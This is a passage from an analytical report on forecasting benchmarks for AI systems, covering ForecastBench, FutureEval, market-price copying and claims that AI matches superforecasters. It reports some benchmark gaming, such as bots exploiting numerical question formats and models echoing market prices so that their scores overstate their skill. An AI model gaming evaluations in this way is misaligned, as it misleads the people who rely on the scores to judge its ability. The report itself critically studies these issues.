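Shared causes also reward forecasters for taking risks. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that determines the bias of many later tosses. If the hidden coin lands heads, each later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Forecasters don't see the hidden coin, so the honest forecast for every toss is 50%. Paleka and colleagues use the log score, but the Brier score gives the same order:

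| Forecast of heads on every toss | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second whichever way the hidden coin lands. With 100 tosses, the honest forecaster wins this three-way contest only about 4% of the time. The scoring rule is still proper, but a prize or the top leaderboard spot goes to the best actual score.

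People respond to this incentive. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who set out to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each answer right. They don't know whether AI forecasters do the same, and they doubt that current models are consistent enough to apply one assumption across a whole set of questions. But a leaderboard can reward boldness even if nobody intends it. Among 173 bots, some will happen to lean toward the outcome that occurs, and their scores will overstate their skill.

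Bot developers have also found ways to gain from a question's format. On some numerical questions in FutureEval, they put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more accurate. Human forecasters, who draw their distributions on a screen, couldn't easily do the same. When Metaculus discovers this problem, it now converts the question to a format that removes the advantage. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots escape the penalty for their worst answers.

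Adding more questions from the same months doesn't solve the problem of bold bets, because the same uncertain events still decide the answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast date and the resolution date. Questions about two different years can still depend on the same election if a system answers all of them before the vote. For a live benchmark, this means waiting for one set of uncertainties to resolve before asking the next set of questions.

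## What does a score on market-sourced questions measure?

Benchmark designers can take questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms instead of writing their own. Thousands are available, with rules, deadlines and usually a crowd price. But a system can score well by repeating that price, so a good score may show only that the market was accurate. The forecaster's contribution is its improvement on the price, and on ForecastBench most AI systems do worse than the market.

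### Why researchers use market prices

In a typical market, a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, a price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of 60%. A trader who believes the true probability is 70% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Platforms keep dated price records, so evaluators can compare a forecast with the market price from the same day.

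Collective forecasts are a demanding comparison. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

A price isn't necessarily the average trader's belief, though. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) mentions this caveat, which comes from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose all traders have the same budget and spend it on whichever side looks cheap to them. At a price of 50 cents, half of them must put the event's probability above 50% and half below, but their average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. For scoring, the price's track record matters more than whether it matches the average belief.

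### How GPT-4.5 topped the market questions

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues, who run the benchmark, found that it ranked first because its answers stayed close to the market forecasts included in the prompt. The correlation between the two was 0.994. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the market was half a percentage point.

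The correlation alone would be weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because many of ForecastBench's market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, and competent forecasters will mostly agree on those. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying.

Even if the prompt omits the market price, a model may find it through search or have seen it in training. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. If a model has learned from those bets, comparing it with the market partly compares the market with itself.

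### The score for copying

ForecastBench's prompts show the price from about ten days before forecasts are due. The benchmark then grades each forecast against a newer price, from the due date itself. With *f* as the forecast, *m* as the due-date price and *o* as the outcome,

adjusted score = (*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)².

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. To put the average on a 0-to-100 scale, the benchmark adds back *C*, the market's own average Brier score, and applies the Brier Index formula that Kučinskas and colleagues introduced:

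market index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + *C*)).

Dominus reconstructed this calculation from the benchmark's public code and data. On August 11, 2026, *C* was 0.0769, which gives these scores:

| Forecaster | Average adjusted score | Market index |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copies the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
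| Cassi (AI system) | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

The first two rows differ because market prices incorporated new information in those ten days. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the market's Brier score improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767.

A model without web access could not reach 72.3 by copying, because the prompts contain only the older price. Dominus says nobody could, but a system with search can look up the current price just before it submits. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price on its tournament leaderboard because systems there have tools like search.

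The index can also change when no forecasts change. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, but their market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because *C* had risen by 37%. In April, copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.8 that Good Judgment reported for the best AI that month.

### How many forecasters beat the market?

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, randomly redrawing each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score might vary by chance. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

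The forum post says these entries lost to the price they "were shown", but the adjusted score uses the newer due-date price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price on average. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 (75%) scored no better than the shown price, and 239 (88%) scored no better than the due-date price. These counts include no significance test, but they support Dominus's main point that most entries add nothing to the price.

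The tests found no significant winner, but they could have missed a system that beat the market. With 527 tests, an entry needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction for multiple testing on its own, and the lowest p-value that 2,000 random redraws can give is 0.0005. Even a system that beat the market in every redraw would have failed unless at least five others had done the same.

Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market:

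| | Lead over the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two tests don't need correcting because other people had already singled out both forecasters. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute named in July because it was already leading the leaderboard. By Dominus's count, 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market before correction. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market and their results were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one did as well as Cassi.

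*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), whose authors develop forecasting systems, reaches similar conclusions from a separate analysis of ForecastBench data. In the July 2024 round, the market's Brier score of 0.069 beat those of all 130 model configurations, and 14 of the top 15 configurations had received the market price in their prompts.

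The two analyses disagree on how far the superforecasters beat the market in that round. Dominus gives Brier scores of 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market on 57 questions, while Vaticinus gives 0.087 and 0.131 on 56. The most likely reason is that Vaticinus used the older market price, which is the one the superforecasters saw. If so, much of their advantage over that price may come from having ten more days of news.

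### The same models with and without the price

ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that adding the price raised the score in 29 of 30 such comparisons, by a median of about 16 index points. The median score without the price was 51.5, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price it was 68.1, below the 70.9 for copying the price unchanged, so on balance the models' adjustments made the market's forecast worse.

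These models had no web search, so a system that does its own research would probably gain less from seeing the price. The size of the gain is uncertain even for simple models. Dominus's medians imply an improvement of about 0.13 in Brier score, while Vaticinus found a median improvement of 0.033 in the July 2024 round. Different models and question sets may explain the difference. Both analyses found that seeing the price improved scores, and in Vaticinus's data all 17 model families improved.

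### What does a forecast add to the price?

Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's doesn't penalize copying the market price. When everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction changes every forecaster's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. GPT-4o, whose prompt included the market price, still came first in the July 2024 ranking relative to the market.

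Vaticinus therefore measured how much better the price and the forecast together predict the outcome than the price alone does. It fitted one statistical model to the price and another to both, then compared how likely each made the actual outcomes:

contribution = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of questions. A perfect copy of the price contributes zero, however accurate the price is. Adding a useless forecast still improves the fit slightly by chance, by about 1/(2*N*) on average, so Vaticinus subtracts that amount.

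Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, leading AI models contributed about 0.001 per question, with no sign of improvement over time. Superforecasters contributed about 0.09 in the one round with human data. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the difference was 0.087 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.177). This is decent evidence that superforecasters added more, but the interval is too wide to show how much more. Outside teams' systems, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.004, but about zero when their best round is excluded.

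*AIA Forecaster* reports a more favorable result for AI. On heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the paper's AI system, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either. The weights were chosen to fit the outcomes best, with about a third of the weight on the system. The system searches for news, so it may have found something that traders missed. But this was a backtest, so leaked information could also have produced the improvement.

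Trading profits would be more direct evidence, and Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a final test. FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), but a company's claim is much weaker evidence than an audited trading record.

### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. It backtested the AI on decisions since November 2024, with controls intended to prevent leakage. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, as Harford (2026) also says in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

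Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* quotes the newspaper's explanation. The AI wrote before the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says they did better than the market and the AI in September 2025. They gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% before it caught up. Their advantage over the market on that one decision was less than 0.01 in Brier score. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* offers stronger support, quoting the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss as finding in 2025 that superforecasters had continued to beat the market on Fed decisions.

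The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI test covered only about 14 decisions. Market forecasts of Fed decisions also leave little room for improvement. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi outperformed professional forecasters. The AI test is a useful example of an AI relying on market prices, but it can't show whether AI systems do so on other subjects.

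### Is it wrong to use the price?

The human forecasters on ForecastBench also saw a market price for each of the 90 market questions in their set, and some superforecasters used these prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Using public information is part of forecasting, and a person who needs a probability to make a decision has little reason to care whether it came from a market. Some researchers deliberately build on the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which covers markets on whether particular words will be mentioned, gives a model the price and asks it to revise that number using news and company documents. The method then combines the revised forecast with the price.

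Copying the market price becomes a problem when people treat the score as evidence of independent judgment. Paleka and colleagues argue that human forecasters on these platforms at least have an incentive to beat the crowd. They suggest using benchmarks to measure a system's advantage over the crowd, in which case researchers could openly give every system the past prices. Vaticinus recommends reporting accuracy separately from what a system adds beyond the price.

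Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. One anonymous leaderboard entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that this resemblance doesn't prove copying. A system might have looked up the current price, used the one in its prompt or reached a similar number independently. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so it is hard to tell which of these happened.

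Comparing runs with and without the market price shows more clearly what the score measures, at least for models that can't search for the price. ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard withholds the price, and Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this leaderboard "tells the real story" on market questions. The institute has since told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard.

### When the price is about the rules

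Traders are paid according to the resolution, so they bet on how the resolver will apply the rules as well as on what will happen. The probability they care about is

P(resolves Yes) = P(event) × P(Yes, if it happens) + P(no event) × P(Yes, if it doesn't).

The Polymarket question about a "permanent" Iran peace deal shows the difference. Suppose there was a 60% chance of a deal that most people would call peace. If it happened, there was a 70% chance that the resolver would count it as permanent, and if it didn't, a 2% chance of a mistaken Yes. The contract would then be worth about 43 cents:

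0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.428.

That price is the right probability for the contract, but it is 17 points below the probability of peace in the ordinary sense. A model that forecasts peace and answers 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.274, while one that copies the price gets 0.245. Copying scores better because the price already reflects the traders' reading of the rules, so the model doesn't have to read them.

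A possible 50–50 settlement changes the price too. If a market has a 4% chance of Yes and a 10% chance of a split, a "Yes" share is worth 4 + 5 = 9 cents. This price would look too high in a benchmark that drops split questions, because the chance of Yes is only 4.4% if there is no split.

These differences matter even more when researchers use prices in place of outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* treats the price as the best available estimate of the true probability when it does not use real resolutions. Using prices removes the luck of individual outcomes, but it also penalizes a model that is right to disagree with the market.

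### What markets ask about

Platforms list what their users want to bet on or discuss. Karger and colleagues' count of ForecastBench questions shows how much the topics differ:

| Topic | Polymarket (914 questions) | Metaculus (722) | Manifold (372) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| Politics and governance | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Economics and business | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Science and technology | 2% | 24% | 18% |
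| Security and defense | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Health and biology | 0.3% | 10% | 2% |
| Everything else | 8% | 23% | 52% |

This count has no separate category for cryptocurrency, but Paleka and colleagues say that Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions about crypto prices. Manifold has many personal questions, such as "Will I go to the gym today?" Overall, the platforms overrepresent sports and US politics and economics. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of the questions of general interest.

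The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions because they often require judgment about new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some of the institute's own examples don't fit this description, such as whether Lionel Messi will outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer these using sports and climate databases, so a system good at looking up statistics could do well on both without much judgment about politics or war.

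The mix also affects how much skill a benchmark can detect. If a market's price is 3% and the true chance is 1%, a perfect forecaster beats the market by an average of 0.0004 in Brier score. If the price is 50% and the true chance is 70%, the advantage is 0.04, a hundred times as large. About half of ForecastBench's market prices are as extreme as 3%, so nearly all of a forecaster's advantage has to come from the other half.

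The million-question study found that market prices were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects, so matching the market on those subjects is less of an achievement than its overall record suggests.

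## Do the claims that AI matches the best human forecasters hold up?

The first claims that AI forecasts as well as people rested on backtests, where a small leak could have decided the result. Live questions provide much better evidence. In mid-2025 the best AI systems were still well behind the best human forecasters, but by late 2026 neither had a clear lead.

### The backtests of 2024 and 2025

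Halawi and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.179 in early 2024, worse than the 0.149 of the crowd on the forecasting platforms that supplied the questions. Their paper's title claimed only that language models were approaching human level, and the humans in the comparison were ordinary platform users rather than superforecasters. At least 3.8% of the questions in their dataset gave away their answers, so the true gap may have been somewhat larger.

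Later that year, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety called their own system superhuman. On 177 past Metaculus questions it scored 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the crowd. Its lead depended on a final correction called Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of every forecast:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*.

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. Before the correction, the system scored 0.0999 and did worse than the crowd. Phan and colleagues didn't apply the same correction to the crowd, although it often improves crowd forecasts too.

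A lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions is also tiny. If the system had learned the answers to two questions it would otherwise have put at 50%, its average score would have improved by 0.0028. Critics suspected leaks from articles the search engine had misdated and from confusion about the model's training cutoff. When Halawi informally tried the system on different questions, the result did not replicate.

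*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a more careful claim. The system scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. But the superforecasters had answered before anyone knew the outcomes, so leaks could help only the AI. If the system had learned the answers to about 3% of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty for it, that would account for its whole lead. The paper's audit of the system's searches can't rule that out. Its live test compared the system with market prices rather than superforecasters, and covered only 64 markets.

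None of these results shows that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters by 2025. They also don't show that leakage produced the scores, but AI was clearly behind those forecasters in live results from the same period.

### ForecastBench's parity claim

In October 2025, the best AI model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.081, even though GPT-4.5's prompts included market prices, which it followed closely. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year. Extrapolating from that trend, they projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

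Some people thought AI had matched the best human forecasters by the following summer. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander relied partly on what startup founders said about their trading, including one founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

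The Forecasting Research Institute responded two weeks later with its own data, reporting that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Now Cassi and one anonymous entry had passed them on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

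The results described as "statistically indistinguishable" differ from one another. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A value of 0.14 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a superforecaster lead at least as large as the measured one 14% of the time. That is too weak to show that the superforecasters are better, but it isn't evidence that the two are equal. Under the usual normal approximation, the 95% interval for the Google DeepMind comparison would include a human lead almost three times as large as the measured one.

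The institute qualified its claim, writing that AI had "likely" reached parity, that the intervals overlapped substantially and that the results might shift as more questions resolved. By mid-September the gap was even smaller. Harford gives 68.9 for superforecasters on the benchmark's 0-to-100 index and 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, a difference of about 0.0006 in Brier score. The parity claim applies only to systems built for forecasting, since language models without special tuning scored just over 61, slightly below the 62.8 for ordinary people.

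### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made all their forecasts in July 2024, so they share no questions with a system that joined in 2026, and the benchmark has to compare them indirectly. On dataset questions, it can compare the superforecasters with models that also took part in 2024, those models with later ones, and the later ones with Cassi. Each step adds error. Three independent steps with a standard error of 0.01 each, for example, would give the final comparison a standard error of about 0.017, nearly as large as the gap in October 2025.

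The chain can also introduce a bias. If a model that links two periods got worse because its knowledge was out of date, the method would count some of that decline as harder questions and give newer systems too much credit. The institute warns that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time."

The superforecasters' overall score has changed even though they have made no new forecasts. It was 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in early 2026, and an index of 68.9 corresponds to roughly 0.097. AI may have caught up only because the human score got worse.

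The figures for market questions suggest otherwise. Converting the April index scores that Good Judgment reported back to Brier scores, and using Dominus's data for August, shows how each side compared with the market price:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, compared with the market | 0.017 better | 0.017 better |
| Best AI, compared with the market | 0.002 worse | 0.022 better |

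The superforecasters' position didn't change, while the best AI score improved by about 0.024. Cassi's August figure is uncertain, and choosing the top system at each date favors lucky ones. Still, the apparent progress on market questions does not come from a falling human score.

Good Judgment has a different complaint about the baseline. The 2024 superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. In randomized trials by the Good Judgment Project, the research program that identified the first superforecasters, teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells forecasts from such teams, but its objection is reasonable. A tie on ForecastBench doesn't show that AI would match a team of superforecasters working on a client's question for months. Good Judgment says language models haven't equaled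 its forecasters in client work, although it admits the sample is small.

On the other hand, AI systems on ForecastBench can't revise their forecasts after submission either. The human score is also for the group's median forecast, which usually beats most of the group's members. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' October update complained that comparing one model with a crowd was unfair to AI. That objection applies less to Cassi, which combines forecasts from several models. But Harford's description of 68.9 as the score of a "typical superforecaster" probably understates the AI result, because a typical individual would score lower.

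New human forecasts would help answer this question more than further adjustments to the old ones. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### The shrinking gap on FutureEval

FutureEval avoids the problem of an old baseline because its professional forecasters (the Pros) and its bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus forms a team from the ten best bots, which it selects using other questions, and compares the two teams' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

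100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

The table below shows the Pros' lead, based on Metaculus's reports on the second quarter of 2025, spring 2026 and summer 2026. The last column converts the lead into probabilities, using a geometric average.

| Season | Pros' lead per question | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
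| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6.0 to 6.6 (inferred from the p-value) | 0.3% lower |

In its July reply to the parity claim, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as finding that Pros led the bots "by a large margin." That was out of date by September 2, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

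The Pros' lead over the bots fell by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The drop is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Metaculus notes that the first four results fit a constant lead of about 15 points, which would mean that the bots were unlucky in the second quarter of 2025 and that the drop slightly exaggerates their improvement. The improvement may also have been more gradual than the table suggests, because Metaculus reports no comparison with Pros for the seasons in between.

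### Why p = 0.935 doesn't prove a tie

A test on very few questions would often give a high p-value even if one team was much better, so the summer p-value of 0.935 does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the two teams are equally good.

A lead of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer data are compatible with either team being up to six points ahead, but not with anything close to the Pros' 20-point lead of a year earlier.

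To show that two teams are equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin that counts as equal in practice, preferably in advance, and show that the difference lies within it. The usual test requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to fit inside the margin. For summer, that interval runs from about −5.0 to 5.5, so the result would support equality to within six points but not three. With spring and summer combined, each weighted by its precision, the Pros lead by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 4.1.

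In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the teams' average scores were close because the bots tended to win by larger margins. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The Pros were therefore probably still slightly better on a typical spring question.

Individual bots did worse than the bot team. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten did so in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. The best single bot in spring trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points. Adding more bots helps only if they are good. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points. The near-tie is between a team of people and a combination of ten systems by different developers, and someone who buys access to one of those systems gets a weaker forecaster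 than the combination.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same public leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held first place and five of the top ten spots. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, but he is cautious about the results and compares them to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close.

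A high rank in the Cup can overstate a forecaster's skill. Metaculus' own bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the spring Cup 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, in the lower half of that group. Most of the people it beat had skipped a lot of questions, which a bot has no reason to do. Bots that finish first or third have also beaten the regular participants, so those results are much more impressive. But they are the best results among many bots, and some luck probably contributed. The fall Cup is scheduled to end on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026) and won't add to the evidence until then.

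In November, Alexander claimed that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that they equal it, give or take a few points. Some bots have beaten top humans in some tournaments, but nobody has shown that AI forecasters in general do.

### Could ambiguity or leakage explain the near-tie?

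Memorized outcomes can't explain the AI systems' scores, because both benchmarks use live questions. Copying human forecasts can't explain them either, since the FutureEval bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts and Cassi did better than the market price.

The bots' advantage from late news is harder to dismiss. The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes. If every question concerned an event with a 20% chance of happening at some point in the next 60 days, about 1.1% of the events would happen during those three days. If the bots then forecast 99% and the Pros were still at 20%, the bots would gain 160 points on each question whose event had happened, or an average of about 1.8 points across all questions. That exceeds the Pros' spring lead. The real effect must be much smaller, because the Pros could update until the question closed and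 many questions were about scheduled statistics. But it could easily be larger than the 0.26 points that separated the teams in summer.

Timing alone could also explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. The lead was 0.0047, and ten days of news improved market prices by 0.0076 on average, so a gap that size could arise if the superforecasters had finished their research six days earlier relative to the due date than Cassi did.

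One wrong resolution could also decide who comes out ahead. If the Pros said 15% and the bots 5% on a question that Metaculus resolved incorrectly, correcting it would move the score by 121 points. Over the 99 spring questions, that is 1.2 points per question, almost exactly the Pros' lead. But to restore a lead of 20 points per question, about 15 of the 99 resolutions would have to be wrong, all in the bots' favor, which is far above any error rate researchers have measured for carefully written questions.

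The format of the questions may have slightly inflated the bots' results. In spring they were 3.5 points ahead on numerical questions, where the whole-number trick may have helped some bots, and 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions. There were only 27 numerical questions, though, so the difference may be luck.

Most of these faults also existed in the second quarter of 2025, when FutureEval used nearly the same procedure and the Pros won by 20 points, so those faults can't explain why the Pros' lead almost disappeared. Ambiguity and late news could change which side is narrowly ahead, but most of AI's improvement must be real.

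These tests haven't covered whether AI does equally well on less conventional questions. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute was preparing a benchmark to test this.

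## Which design suits which purpose, and what must a careful evaluation do?

Every design has some fault. Live questions are the best basis for a claim about human-level skill, and backtests are the fastest way to improve a system. Using market questions saves most of the work of writing and resolving them, but a system can copy the market price. The table's last column lists only what changes when a question comes from a market.

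| | Live | Retrospective | If market-sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Unclear wording may surface only after people have forecast | Evaluators can see which questions caused trouble, but dropping them can bias the sample | The platform's rules and resolver decide, and the price reflects how traders read the rules |
| Logical leakage | None | Likely, unless every possible answer was verifiable when researchers chose the questions | Choosing only resolved markets causes it |
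| Retrieval leakage | None if the event is still open | Common with date-limited web search, rare with saved pages | Searches may also turn up the price |
| Memory leakage | None | Possible for anything before the model's release | Training data may also include old crowd forecasts |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Hours | No change |
| Cost | Writing, waiting and resolving | Saving or screening a great many pages | Writing and resolving cost almost nothing |
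| Sample size | Often a few hundred | Thousands | Thousands, many about the same event |
| Topic range | Broad, but favors events that resolve soon | Broad, but favors events in the news | Mostly what people like to bet on |
| Human comparison | People can answer the same questions at the same time | Only old human forecasts, which had no leaks to help them | The price is a strong comparison but easy to copy |

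### Combining the designs

Some benchmarks record evidence live and test models on it later. *ForecastGym* ran searches about open Polymarket and Kalshi questions every two days, using four commercial search services, and saved the results. After the questions had resolved, models made their forecasts from the saved results, so every model read the same pages, all dating from before the outcome.

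The team also repeated some searches after the questions had resolved, to see what an ordinary backtest would have found. Even with date limits, the new results practically stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of 60 questions, depending on the search service. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 to 0.194 with these results, compared with 0.224 with the pages saved from the original searches.

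Such a record contains only the results of searches someone made at the time, so it can't test a system that would have searched for something else. Scores also depend heavily on the search service. Switching services moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models' scores differed by only 0.027 when they read the same pages.

Prediction markets can be used with either live or replayed questions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes live questions from Polymarket and scores AI agents by how much they improve on the market price. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved Polymarket questions and lets the model read only posts from before the as-of date in a saved copy of Reddit. It reports the model's score next to that of the market price on the same date.

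| Combination | Example | Main weakness | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live questions written for the test | Part of FutureEval | Slow and laborious | Comparing AI with people |
| Live market questions | Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Systems can copy the price | Testing whether a system beats the market |
| Live searches, replayed later | *ForecastGym* | Can't test new searches | Ranking models on equal evidence |
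| Backtest on saved pages | Bench to the Future, *FutureSim* | Memory leakage, limited sources | Development |
| Market-sourced backtest on saved pages | Ye and colleagues | The same, plus remembered crowd forecasts | Development, with the market as a comparison |
| Backtest on the filtered web | *OracleProto* | Leaks that get past the filter | Development of systems that search widely |

### Which design for which purpose?

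Developers need feedback within hours, on the same questions each time, so a backtest on saved pages suits them best. A bias of 0.01 does little harm if they are looking for an improvement of 0.05. They should hold back some questions for a final check, because repeated tuning can fit a system to the quirks of its test set. FutureSearch lists such overfitting among the reasons that trading strategies with good backtests usually fail later. It also notes that the usable window is only a few months long, because earlier questions would require building the forecaster on older, weaker models.

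Systems being ranked need to answer the same questions on the same day. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) makes this point about live trading contests, where nobody can repeat a run for an agent that enters late. Replaying recorded searches solves the problem of late entry for models released before the questions opened. The evaluator also has to decide whether to rank models, which should share a search service, or complete systems, which should each use their own.

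A claim of human-level skill needs live questions that people and AI answer at the same time, without seeing each other's forecasts. It also needs a preset margin for equality. Suppose the two sides really are equally good, their score differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the questions come in related groups of four with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. For an 80% chance of showing that they are within 0.01 of each other, the evaluator needs

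((1.645 + 1.28) × 0.15 / 0.01)² × 1.3 ≈ 2,500 questions.

This would take more than eight years at FutureEval's pace of about 100 questions per season for its professional forecasters. A margin of 0.02 would need only about 630 questions, but it would hide differences as large as those that have separated AI from superforecasters.

Trading profit, which Paleka and colleagues recommend as the final test, is hard to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. They cite an experiment in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost 16% to 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The gap between platforms suggests that profit measures much more than forecasting, so an evaluator who reports profit should also report a proper score.

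### Before forecasting

This invented example illustrates what a careful evaluation involves. A team wants to know whether its new forecaster, A, is better than its current one, B. It plans a live test with 500 yes-or-no questions, 200 from prediction markets and 300 of its own.

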